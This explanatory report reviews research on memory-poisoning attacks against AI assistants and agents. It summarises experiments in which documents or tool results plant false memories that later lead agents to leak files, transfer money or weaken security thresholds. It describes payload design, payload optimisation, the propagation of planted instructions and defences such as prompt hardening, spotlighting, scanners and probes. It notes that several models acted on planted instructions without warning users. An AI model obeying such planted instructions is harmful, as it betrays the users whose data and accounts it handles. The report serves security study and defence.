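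The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Microsoft could find the planted recommendations because the companies behind them used near-identical wording in widely shared links, and Socket could find the malicious packages because the thieves published them where anyone could examine them. A single email written for one person's assistant, like those in the MEMGHOST experiments, would leave no public trace. Outsiders also cannot check Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak.

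A lack of complaints from victims is weak evidence too. If each victim independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing and reporting a planted memory, the chance that none of 500 victims reported one would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%.

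## An experiment on false memories that act in later conversations

In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues tested an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document makes an assistant store a false memory about its user. The memory has no effect until a later request makes it relevant. They tested six models using 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. Because they planted the memories themselves, they could follow each one from the document to any harm it caused.

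Like the supplier in the invoice example, the attacker controls only a document and takes no part in the later conversation. The document could be a web page, an email or a file in a code repository.

### One payload for any document

Pulipaka and colleagues looked for one payload that an attacker could reuse with any false memory in any document. One copy of a language model, Kimi-K2.5, proposed payloads, while another copy examined the failures and suggested improvements. The researchers tried the proposals on a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, over about 200 rounds. They then tested 30 successful candidates on two older Claude models and kept the best one. None of these models was among the six in the main tests, so the results show how well the payload works on models it was not developed on.

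The payload imitated the end of the document and then continued with what looked like a note from the user. In a side test on three models, leaving out the fake ending changed the average success rate by less than five percentage points, so removing such endings would not be much of a defence. The style of the request mattered far more. On GPT-5.4, the average success rate ranged from 2.5% to 97.5% across five styles.

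The high rates in this study therefore apply to a well-prepared attacker. An older payload, disguised as a review by the user, got GPT-5.5 to store false preferences and beliefs in only 4.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none, but it succeeded in 79.0% of cases on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The documents came from 15 sources, including legal filings, news articles, emails and program code. Of the 700 false memories, 500 were behavioural and concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or identity, such as a liking for one brand of soft drink. The other 200 concerned actions, meaning how an agent should carry out its work. One of these would raise the threshold for a security alarm from 5 failed logins to 50.

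### Three stages and three rates

The researchers measured each stage of the attack separately. The injection rate is the share of documents that make the assistant store a memory with the attacker's intended meaning. The retrieval rate is the share of stored false memories that the memory system brings back in a later conversation. The adversarial usage rate is the share of later conversations in which the false memory affects the assistant's replies or actions, counting only conversations where the memory is already in the context. In the paper's abstract, the researchers report that planted memories caused the attacker's intended actions in 60–89% of evaluations. This is a usage rate for requests related to the memory, so it excludes attacks that failed at injection or retrieval. In the introduction, they wrongly call the same figures retrieval rates. In the abstract on the website of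 ICML, a machine-learning conference, Pulipaka and colleagues base the figures on successful injections instead of retrievals.

For the later stages, the researchers used 400 of the false memories, half behavioural and half about actions. They tested each one in a new conversation that did not include the original document. Behavioural memories were tested in a chat of three to six turns, and action memories in a simulated workspace built with OpenClaw, where an agent had a task and some files. Half of the requests were related to the subject of the planted memory, and the rest were unrelated.

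### What the models stored and what they used

The table gives injection rates for assistants that save memories through a tool, and usage rates for related requests.

| Model | Stored, behavioural | Stored, actions | Used, behavioural | Used, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
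| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored memories about actions, but it stored most of the behavioural ones. When it saved nothing, it often warned the user about a suspicious instruction in the document, whereas the other models mostly answered the question without mentioning the instruction. In some tests, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised the attack in their reasoning but still did not warn the user. Ignoring the instruction without a warning protects the memory but gives the user no reason to distrust the document.

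When Claude did save a false memory, it typically began its reply by saying so. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as a full success only if the reply concealed it. Pulipaka and colleagues did not require this, so an attentive user could have noticed and reversed some of the attacks they counted as successes.

The models differed much less in how they used action memories than in how they stored them. Memories meant to leak data were among the hardest to plant, but every model acted on them more often than on any other kind. Claude acted on them in 44.4% of tests and Gemini in 66.7%, counting both related and unrelated requests. This is likely because an instruction to send files to an outside address looks suspicious in a stranger's document, but looks like the user's own habit once it is in memory.

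The subject of the later request made the largest difference. The memory system retrieved 90–98% of the planted memories when the request was related to them, but only 3–18% when it was not. Even when an unrelated memory was placed in the context, the models used behavioural memories in at most 6% of conversations and action memories in 6–17%. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to "contextual assimilation", meaning that a planted memory works best when it resembles useful background for the task, because the model can then follow it and still do what the user asked.

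### The same model in different software

Pulipaka and colleagues also ran three of the models in one another's set-ups, which were modelled on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. From a sample of 100 false memories, GPT-5.5 stored 97% in the ChatGPT set-up, 3% in the Claude set-up and 1% in the Gemini set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 36% in the Claude set-up and 77% in the ChatGPT set-up.

Each swap replaced the system prompt, the memory tool, the placement of memories and the document format together, so the test can't show which of these protected GPT-5.5. The document format may have helped. The researchers found that ChatGPT gave its model an uploaded document as plain text without a visible wrapper, while Claude's software enclosed it in labelled tags and Gemini's put it in a structured record. Without a wrapper, little in the context separates a note at the end of the document from the user's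 real question. The warning in Claude's system prompt that stored memories may be malicious may also have helped.

Claude's resistance comes partly from the model and partly from its set-up. In ChatGPT's set-up, Claude stored 56% of the action memories, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5. In its own set-up it stored only 6%, so a developer who builds a different assistant on the same model cannot count on a rate that low.

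The set-ups were also approximations, which the researchers reconstructed from leaked system prompts and the assistants' own descriptions of how documents appeared in their context. They found no memory-writing tool in the leaked Gemini prompts, so they added a simple one. Each model name in the table therefore refers to the model together with its reconstructed set-up.

In further tests, a separate manager saved the memories. It received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the false memory had to appear in the reply first. The researchers adapted the payload to this, but every model's injection rate was still lower than with a memory tool. For GPT-5.5, the rate fell to 75.0% for behavioural memories and 46.5% for actions. A manager that also reads the document would not provide this protection.

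The injection rate also depended on which model ran the manager. When five managers processed the same conversations, the average rate ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The main tests used Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five, and many real managers might therefore store less. The researchers conclude that the choice of manager matters more than the choice of assistant, but their figures don't clearly support this. With Flash-Lite as the manager, the rate varied between assistants from 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 82.9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

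Depending on the retrieval method, planted memories can be retrieved even when the request is unrelated to them. In the main tests, another language model chose the relevant memories and usually left out planted ones unrelated to the request. The researchers also tried a similarity search that took the five closest matches from a store of 40 to 60 memories, and it retrieved 98–99% of the action memories even for unrelated tasks. The other memories in the store were ordinary ones about a user, so an instruction about work procedures was probably among the closest matches for almost any work request.

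The search returned 3–6% of the unrelated behavioural memories when it retrieved five memories and 34–44% when it retrieved fifteen. *MemPoison* (2026) also found that retrieving more memories gives a poisoned one more chances to enter the context, especially when an attack depends on several records appearing together. Developers can't simply choose the smallest number, because a wider search may also find more genuine information. In one memory product that *MemoryDojo* (2026) examines, retrieving a fact can also bring back a poisoned record linked to it.

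### From three rates to one

For action memories and related requests, the product of the three rates for GPT-5.5 is:

0.915 × 0.96 × 0.79 ≈ 0.69

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it is:

0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.04

On these estimates, the attack would achieve its aim about 69 times in 100 on GPT-5.5 and about 4 times in 100 on Claude.

The calculation assumes that the memories an attack stores are as likely as any others to be retrieved and used. This may not be true, because the memories in the later tests did not come from the attack. The researchers asked each model directly to save the false memory, and when a model refused, they substituted a version that a more compliant model had saved. Claude saved only 56.5% of the action memories even on direct request, so its usage rate of 60% covers many memories that it had refused to save. The researchers chose this design because the attack stored too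 few action memories on Claude to give a meaningful usage rate.

They also followed the attack's own memories through all three stages on five models, leaving out DeepSeek. For action memories and related requests, the full attack succeeded in 65% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 3% on Claude. These coupled rates are close to the products above, but partly by coincidence. GPT-5.5 stored only 79% of the memories in this part of the test, compared with 91.5% in the main one, and higher retrieval and usage rates made up for much of the difference. The paper does not explain why GPT-5.5 stored fewer memories here.

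Claude's 3% comes from three stored memories in 100 attempts, which is good evidence that few attacks got into memory. The system retrieved all three memories and Claude acted on each of them. This is weak evidence about what Claude does with the attacks that get into memory, because three cases out of three are statistically compatible with a true usage rate as low as about 29%.

The two models were much closer on behavioural memories, where the full attack succeeded in 58% of related cases on GPT-5.5 and 52% on Claude. Claude stored fewer of these memories but used more of those it retrieved. The full attack succeeded least often on GPT-5.4, at 41%, even though that model stored 94% of the behavioural memories and would rank among the most vulnerable of the five by injection rate alone.

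These figures each describe a single later request, but a stored memory can affect many. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found that a poisoned memory could still work after a series of harmless tasks. When every memory was always in the context, GPT-5.5 acted on a planted action memory in about 13% of unrelated tasks. If the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in ten tasks would be 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. The real figure is probably lower, because a memory that doesn't fit one task may not fit the next either.

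### Defences written into the prompt

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that change only the text around the document. Two use prompt hardening, which adds instructions not to save memories based on outside content. They wrote a short version by hand and refined a longer one with GEPA, a search method that uses a language model to rewrite the instructions after analysing failures. The refined version tells the model to save something only if the user asks for it in their own typed question. The third defence, spotlighting, puts markers around the document and adds a reminder that its content is untrusted. The fourth combines spotlighting with the handwritten instructions.

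The researchers then repeated their payload search with a defence in place, which produced an adaptive attack. The table gives injection rates for behavioural memories, first with the ordinary payload and then with the adaptive one.

| Model | Handwritten instructions | Refined instructions | Spotlighting | Handwritten instructions and spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% → 93.2% | 0.0% → 2.6% | 69.6% → 84.0% | 16.0% → 26.4% |
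| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% → 90.4% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 1.8% → 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% → 6.6% | 0% for both | 0% for both | 0% for both |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% for both | 0% for both | 0% for both | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 86.6% → 98.8% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4% → 96.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

No defence worked on every model. The handwritten instructions stopped every attack on Gemini but hardly any on GPT-5.5. Spotlighting worked well on GPT-5.5 but badly on GPT-5.4, a model from the same company. Spotlighting resembles the tags that Reddy and Gujral proposed against EchoLeak, so a company using those tags would have to test them again whenever it changed models.

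The refined instructions did best against the ordinary payload, with rates of at most 6.2%. The adaptive payload raised the rate to 64.6% on Kimi-K2.6, even though the researchers had refined the instructions partly on that model's predecessor. The researchers would have missed this weakness if they had tested only the ordinary payload.

The adaptive attack was also weaker than what a determined attacker might use. The researchers developed it on a stand-in model, and they tuned the version they describe to documents with markers, not to the refined instructions. In several cells it did worse than the ordinary payload. A real attacker could try both, so the higher figure in each pair better indicates the risk.

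The low rates for spotlighting on Kimi-K2.6 also depend on where the payload was. The main tests placed it at the end of the document. When the researchers moved an adaptive payload into the body, the rate for behavioural memories rose from 3% to as much as 61%. On GPT-5.5 it never exceeded 8%. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, attacks on other agents without spotlighting also varied with position, succeeding in 59.6% of cases with the payload at the bottom of the source and 73.3% with it at the top.

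The two sets of instructions did little damage to normal use. The researchers made 840 direct requests to remember something, and the models saved a memory in all but one case. The saved content matched the request in about 95% of cases. None of these requests came with a document, so the test doesn't show whether an assistant would still remember the deadlines in a contract when the user asks it to, and it could not measure any effect of spotlighting on normal use. The study also did not systematically test defences built into the memory system, such as recording where each memory came from or asking the user to review entries.

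### Document scanners and activation probes

A defence can also try to detect the attack before the assistant stores anything. Pulipaka and colleagues had several small open models scan documents for hidden instructions and mark where those instructions began and ended. If a scanner locates the instructions, the software can cut them out and keep the rest of the document. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the attacks and raised no false alarms on the clean documents. It located the hidden instructions correctly in about 96% of the English documents.

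These figures are weak evidence of how well the scanners would detect new attacks. The tests used 20 prepared templates, most in well-known styles, and no payload that an attacker had revised to evade the scanners. In the MEMGHOST tests, a tool that inspects incoming text missed more than 90% of the attacks. A scanner that looks for instructions may also miss an attack that contains none. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a network guide that describes entering a password on an outside site as standard procedure. The guide contains no command to an assistant, but the agent stores the procedure as network policy.

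An activation probe examines the model's internal activity instead of the document, using the same kind of classifier that Ye and colleagues used to study role markers. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes to distinguish clean documents from poisoned ones, using 125 documents with and without a payload. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen poisoned document higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best single-layer probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the model.

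A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because poisoned documents are presumably rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that one document in 10,000 is poisoned. It would raise about 550 false alarms for every attack it caught. Such a probe might still be useful if a flag only stopped the assistant from saving memories from that document, but not if it blocked the document altogether.

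The researchers tested probes only on open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. None of the six models in the main experiment was among them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could build probes for their own models, but outsiders could not check those probes. The probes worked about equally well wherever the payload was in the document. The paper reports no test on an attack revised to evade the probes, so they may partly be detecting the payloads they were trained on.

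### What 24 out of 25 means

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack on the real websites of four assistants. The attack planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude, 22 of 25 on Kimi and 16 of 25 on Gemini. In several of the Gemini failures, the assistant said it couldn't form memories, or said it had saved one that then didn't appear in the list.

The researchers used only documents that had already worked on the same model in their simulation, so these are not general success rates. If the simulation was faithful, nearly all of the documents should have worked again. All six action memories in the Claude sample succeeded. They came from the small share that Claude had stored in the main test, so this result is consistent with an injection rate of 6.5%.

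The checks show that three of the live products behaved much as the simulation predicted and that the attack was not an artifact of the reconstructed prompts. They covered only storage, so they don't show how often ChatGPT or Claude would have acted on the memories later. The paper reports no fixes by the companies.

### Artificial tasks and model judges

Language models wrote most of the test material, including the false memories, the users' later requests and the files in the agents' workspaces. For the related requests, Kimi-K2.5 received the attacker's goal and wrote a conversation that touched on the same subject. Another model rejected conversations that gave the goal away. This is a reasonable way to test what happens when a request is related to a false memory, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in ordinary use. A planted preference about a common task, such as sending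 files, would be relevant to many more requests than a planted belief about border policy.

The tasks may also have given the models little reason to doubt what they remembered. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project, Arora and Menon trained an attacker to plant convincing memories that an agent would retrieve. The agent could look up the correct value with its tools, and it frequently gave that value even with the false memory in its context. A course project is limited evidence, but the result suggests that how often an agent uses a false memory depends on whether it can check the memory against a better source. An agent could check a remembered account balance with its tools, but a false memory about the user's preferences is harder to check.

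Models also judged the results. For behavioural memories, Kimi-K2.5 rated the planted memory's influence on a conversation from 1 (none) to 4 (dominant). Any rating of 2 or more counted as use, so a single mild hint was enough. Counting only ratings of 3 and 4 leaves most of the effect in place, reducing DeepSeek's usage rate across all requests from 45.5% to 38.0% and GPT-5.4's from 21.0% to 16.0%.

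The judge's ratings of 50 conversations agreed with human ratings at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. This measure corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements most. That level of agreement is good enough for comparing models that differ widely, but not for detecting small differences between them.

The paper reports no comparison runs without the planted memory, which is a more serious gap. In one false memory, the user is a devoted customer of KitchenAid mixers. An assistant might well recommend KitchenAid to anyone who asks about mixers, and the judge could count that as the memory's influence. The near-zero rates for unrelated requests don't rule this out, because the brand wouldn't come up in those conversations anyway. The behavioural usage rates are therefore probably somewhat too high.

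This problem affects the results for actions less, since few agents would raise a security threshold from 5 to 50 by coincidence. The researchers checked 80 of the action judge's decisions and found two errors, both of which counted harmless behaviour as use. But the judge was also instructed to count attempts, and even requests for details needed to carry out the action. GPT-5.5's usage rate of 79% therefore means that it accepted the planted instruction in 79% of the tests and completed the harmful action in some smaller, unreported share.

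## One planted instruction followed through five memory systems

Pulipaka and colleagues tested each false memory in a single later conversation, so their main results don't cover what happens to it as an agent keeps working and saving to memory. *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark released in November 2026 by researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft, covers that longer period. The researchers planted one instruction early in a sequence of tasks and let the agent continue for up to 59 more. They repeated this with five memory systems: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora. The instruction affected later tasks in all five, but at very different rates, and most of the difference arose after the instruction had been stored.

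### How the five systems store and retrieve

All five memory systems are open-source programs that a developer can attach to an agent. In the benchmark, each receives a record of every finished task, with the user's request, the agent's messages, the tool calls and their results, and the final answer. The systems differ in what they keep from this record and what they return when the next task begins.

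| System | What it stores | What a later task receives |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | A note on each session, with generated keywords and links to related notes | 5 notes, including linked ones |
| Graphiti | The session's text, plus people and things mentioned in it and facts that connect them | 10 connecting facts |
| Letta | Core blocks, past conversations and an archive | All core blocks, plus 5 results from each of two searches |
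| Mem0 | Short facts that a model extracts from the session | Up to 20 facts |
| Memora | Facts, search cues and records of whole sessions | About 10 facts, plus the session records linked to them |

A-MEM's notes can retain much of the original text, and the system may revise old notes when a related one is added. Letta's core blocks, like the files that OpenClaw loads in every session, reach the model whatever the task. A background process selects what goes into the blocks.

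The main idea of Microsoft's *Memora* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is to separate what the system stores from how it finds it. Short abstractions index the detailed content, and "cue anchors" offer further routes to it. This helps an agent recover details that a summary would lose, but the agent can also recover an attacker's text. In one run, a search returned 12 facts, and Memora added 7 session records linked to them. The search had not found the record with the planted instruction, but that record was linked to a harmless fact, so Memora gave it to the agent.

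### One altered tool result

The tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and involve office work, travel, banking or the messaging service Slack. The researchers joined them into 155 sequences. Of these, 93 use tasks from a single domain, 31 mix the four domains, and the other 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of ordinary conversations.

For each domain, the researchers chose one goal for the attacker: sending a particular email, recommending a particular hotel, transferring $10 to a particular account, or sending a direct message. They added the payload once, and the attacker took no further action. The payload usually appeared in a tool result in the first task, as if the agent had read it in a document or message.

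Every task starts with a fresh context. If x is the user's request in session t, c the memories retrieved for it, τ the record of the finished session and M the memory, the cycle is:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

Here ρ is the system's retrieval method and U is its update method. Unlike the union sign in the earlier notation, U can merge and rewrite entries as well as add them. The record τ includes the agent's own actions, so if a planted memory makes the agent send an email in one session, a description of that email can become a memory for the next. The benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of τ so that an entry isn't copied merely because the software loaded it.

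The researchers used four main measures. The insertion rate is the share of runs in which the memory contains the payload after the session where it arrived. A language model judges whether the payload is present, and counts exact copies, rewordings and fragments. The retrieval rate is the share of later sessions in which the memories given to the agent include any such content. Task-level reach is the share of later sessions in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Run-level reach is the share of runs in which it does so at least once.

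Suppose two runs have ten later tasks each, and the agent carries out the goal in five tasks of one run and none of the other. Task-level reach is 25% (5 of 20) and run-level reach is 50%. If the five tasks were split between the two runs, task-level reach would still be 25%, but run-level reach would be 100%. Neither measure counts the session in which the payload arrives, because the model can follow the payload there without using memory.

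### Nearly always stored, unevenly returned

The table gives results for the sequences within one domain, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the model. In each cell, the left figure is for an ordinary payload and the right figure is for one optimised against that memory system.

| System | Inserted | Retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% → 97.9% | 89.8% → 93.4% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
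| Graphiti | 98.4% → 100% | 33.4% → 30.6% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% → 95.7% | 64.9% → 72.2% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% → 77.4% | 56.7% → 71.7% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% → 98.9% | 86.2% → 92.8% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

With the ordinary payload, four of the systems stored the instruction in at least about 98% of runs, but the share of later tasks affected ranged from 7.8% in Graphiti to 21.0% in A-MEM. Mem0 stored the instruction in only 61% of runs, probably because the model that extracts its facts sometimes left it out.

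Graphiti's rate is low because it separates text from facts. *Zep* (2025) describes a memory graph with separate layers for episodes, the entities mentioned in them, and communities of related entities. According to *Understanding the Graph*, Zep's documentation for a commercial product built on Graphiti, episodes hold the raw data and the links between entities hold the facts. In the benchmark, Graphiti searched the graph and returned only those facts. The researchers inspected one banking run in which an episode contained the payload word for word, but none of the facts returned for a later request mentioned it. A developer who set up Graphiti to return episodes as well might therefore get quite different results.

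Retrieving the instruction did not guarantee that the agent would act on it either. With the ordinary payload, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in about a quarter of the sessions where the instruction was retrieved, and in 14% of those sessions with Mem0.

The researchers produced the optimised payloads by giving a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, a description of each memory system and having it revise the text over several rounds. They tested the revisions on separate tasks with differently named tools, and after each round the model received feedback on whether the instruction had failed at storage, retrieval or action. The optimised payloads then affected between 9.3% of later tasks in Graphiti and 46.3% in Letta. In A-MEM and Letta, the gain came mostly from the agent acting more often on what it retrieved. In Letta, the rate at which it did so rose from 24% to 64%, while the storage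 rate fell slightly. In Mem0, the revised text also got past the extraction step more often.

Some of the optimised payloads had little immediate effect. With Mem0, the agent carried out the goal in 9.7% of the sessions where it first read the payload, but at least once later in 39.8% of runs. With Graphiti, the figures were 4.3% and 30.1%. Many prompt-injection tests measure only the immediate response, so they would have missed most of these attacks.

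The researchers reused the same payloads on three other models. Graphiti had the lowest task-level reach with every model, but the order of the other systems changed. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned the instruction in every later session, and the agent acted on it in 15% of them. GPT-5.6-Luna had received the instruction less often but acted on it about three times as often overall. The researchers changed both the agent's model and the memory system's model, so the comparison can't separate their effects. They had also optimised the payloads for Luna, so an attacker who optimised one for GLM might do better.

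### The original entry and its copies

A planted instruction can last in two ways. It persists if the system keeps returning the entry it wrote when the payload arrived, and it propagates if it spreads to entries the system writes or rewrites later.

In the workshop example, the original entry is the line from the supplier's document about sorting invoices by customer name. When the assistant sorts the March invoices that way, the memory system may save a new note that the March invoices went out in the user's preferred order. If the owner later deletes the original line, the note about March remains, and it describes something that really happened.

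The researchers classified each session in which the instruction came back by whether the agent received only original entries, only later copies, or both. With the ordinary payload, the agent received only originals in 60–82% of these sessions, depending on the system. Optimising the payload made copies much more common. They appeared in 37% of these sessions in Graphiti, 63% in A-MEM, and somewhere in between in the other systems, usually alongside the original. Deleting only the original would have left a copy in the agent's context in every session where one appeared.

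The researchers suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement, and they point out that copies and obedience increased together. This is plausible, but obedience can also produce copies. When an agent carries out the instruction, the session record describes what it did, and the memory system can store that description as another copy. A more persuasive payload would therefore leave more copies even if the copies had no effect on the agent. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations because it didn't remove the copies from some runs and compare the results.

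### Unrelated tasks and older memories

In the mixed sequences, an instruction planted during a banking task could be retrieved during a travel task. This sometimes led the agent to make the transfer, but much less often than in banking tasks. With Memora, the agent pursued the goal in 24.0% of later tasks in the same domain and 3.2% of those in other domains. Retrieval fell far less, from 84% to 71%, so in most tasks in other domains the agent retrieved the instruction but did not follow it. This agrees with Pulipaka and colleagues' finding that a planted memory works best when it fits the current task.

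The researchers then repeated the mixed sequences with a memory that already held about 50 harmless conversations (roughly 500 messages). Each cell below gives the result with an empty memory first, then with the filled one.

| System | Retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
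| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

The systems stored the instruction about as often as before, but it now competed with many other memories for a limited number of places in the context. Letta changed the most, from being the most affected system per task when its memory was empty to never carrying out the goal when its memory was filled.

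The core blocks are the likely reason. An instruction that arrives while they are empty can be stored there and reach every later task, but once they describe a real user, the background process is less likely to add it. Another test in the benchmark supports this explanation. When the researchers planted the optimised payload halfway through the single-domain sequences instead of at the start, Letta's task-level reach fell from 46.3% to 6.7%, while Mem0's rose slightly, from 21.0% to 25.0%. A Letta agent may therefore be most vulnerable in its first days of use.

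The zero for Letta is a weaker result than it looks. It comes from 124 runs (31 sequences with four goals each), so the true run-level rate could be up to about 2.4% if the runs were independent. The optimiser had also worked only with runs that began with empty memories. An attacker who expected a full memory could look for wording that the background process would still promote.

The researchers also tested ordinary recall by asking a question about the earlier conversations after the sequences with a filled memory. A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 gave fewer correct answers if the memory had been poisoned.

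Harmless conversations that come after the attack may offer less protection. In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), an email assistant read one hostile email, then held up to 100 harmless sessions before the user mentioned a sensitive subject such as tax or health. The attack counted as a success only if the assistant emailed all the personal details in the user's message to the attacker. After 100 sessions, the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded in 80–100% of cases, depending on the type of memory, and the success rate showed no steady decline along the way. In MemoryDojo's mixed sequences, by contrast, reach fell with distance from the attack in every system except Letta.

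Differences between the attacks probably explain much of this. Das and colleagues' payload is triggered by one subject, and a hundred conversations about other things hardly compete with it when that subject comes up. But the order of those conversations made a large difference in some of their set-ups. When they shuffled the order in 20 trials, the success rate with a searchable store of past conversations had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. A result from one user's history may therefore be a poor guide to the result from another's.

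### Five percent of tasks, 45% of runs

Memora's result with a filled memory shows why the benchmark needs both measures of reach. The agent pursued the attacker's goal in only 5.32% of later tasks (138 of 2,596), but it did so at least once in 45.16% of runs (56 of 124). For a user whose agent can transfer money, the percentage of runs is closer to the real risk, because one transfer is enough to cause a loss.

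Some of the gap is simple arithmetic, since a run with many tasks has many chances to go wrong. The runs had about 21 later tasks on average. If each task independently had a 5.32% chance of being affected, the share of runs with at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0532)²¹ ≈ 0.68

The observed 45% is well below the estimated 68%. That estimate treats every run as having the average length, but real runs had between 4 and 59 later tasks. Using the actual lengths lowers it to about 59%, because extra tasks in a long run add little once an effect is likely. The remaining difference means that the effects cluster, with the agent acting on the instruction repeatedly in some runs and never in others. Affected runs had an average of about 2.5 affected tasks.

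Letta's affected tasks clustered more sharply in the single-domain test with the ordinary payload, where 15.3% of later tasks were affected and 16.7% of runs had at least one affected task. Those runs had about seven affected tasks each, and the average run had 7.6 later tasks. In an affected run, then, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in almost every later task. This is what one would expect if the instruction either gets into the core blocks or doesn't.

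The cause is less clear for Memora. Copies could produce clusters, because each successful attack adds an entry that later searches can find. Differences between the four goals could also produce them, if the agent is more willing to recommend a hotel than to send money. Either way, an average over all tasks describes few users. A developer could learn more from the distribution across runs, especially if something in the first few sessions predicts which runs go badly.

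### What a comparison of whole products can show

MemoryDojo compares the five systems as complete products, each with its own way of writing memories, searching them and limiting what it returns. Mem0 could return 20 facts where A-MEM returned 5 notes, although one note may contain far more text than 20 facts. The results therefore can't show whether Graphiti's graph reduced the risk or whether returning ten short facts from any kind of store would have done the same. MemoryDojo also tests no defences, and its tasks can't show how much useful memory a safer design gives up, because they come from a benchmark for agents working in a single session.

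*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) held more of the set-up constant. It ran 310 cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with three models, and changed only the memory system: the agent's native files, Mem0, a version of Mem0 with linked entities, or A-MEM. On average, the false memory was stored in 84.2% of cases, was retrieved in 76.1%, influenced the agent in 53.7% and led to the intended harm in 50.3%. As in MemoryDojo, attacks failed most often after retrieval, when the agent had the memory but did not adopt it.

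No memory system was consistently safer. In OpenClaw, replacing the native files with Mem0 lowered the rate of completed attacks by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. In Hermes with MiniMax-M3, the same replacement raised the rate from 34.8% to 48.7%. A developer who chose Mem0 for its results in OpenClaw could therefore have made a Hermes agent less safe.

The contrast was even larger when Chen and colleagues had the agent clean up its memory, using a general request that did not name the bad entry. They counted a repair only if the false memory was gone and every genuine memory the case required had survived. With A-MEM, OpenClaw repaired 88–93% of the poisoned cases and Hermes only 21–49%. Across all the combinations, agents removed or neutralised the false memory in 86.3% of cases but fully repaired only 56.1%, because they often damaged genuine memories too. They ran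 each combination once per case, so small differences between the percentages don't mean much, but the differences here are too large to dismiss.

In one of their cases, the false memory is a rule that the agent may send a smart home's lock and camera details to an after-sales group without asking the owner again. The four memory systems stored it as a line in a file, a database row, a row linked to named entities, and a structured note. Each returned it during a routine maintenance request, and the agent sent the data every time.

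### Whether storing less is a defence

Mem0's lower insertion rate suggests that storing only a few short facts could be a simple precaution, and there is some evidence for this. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* found that attacks succeed more often on agents that read and write memory more aggressively. Das and colleagues tested a limit of 80 characters on each stored entry, less than a fifth of the length of typical successful attack emails in their sample. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack success rate fell from 80% to 20% with Mem0 and from 85% to 30% with a searchable store of past conversations. It stayed at 85% with a plain list of memories that the software loads in full, because the attacker could compress the instruction to fit. The limit also cut off useful memories. With Mem0, average performance on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 79%.

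*MemPoison*, from the proceedings of a computer-security conference in November 2026, presents an attack built to survive selective storage. (The benchmark in the previous section is a separate work with the same name.) The paper first measures how well selection protects against older attacks. AgentPoison plants a false record with a trigger, an unusual phrase that retrieves the record when it appears in a later request. On an agent that stored text word for word, it succeeded in 72% of triggered requests. With Mem0 or LangMem, another system that extracts facts, it succeeded in 2%. The extraction model dropped the trigger as irrelevant, stored it apart from the false content, or reworded it so that later requests no longer matched.

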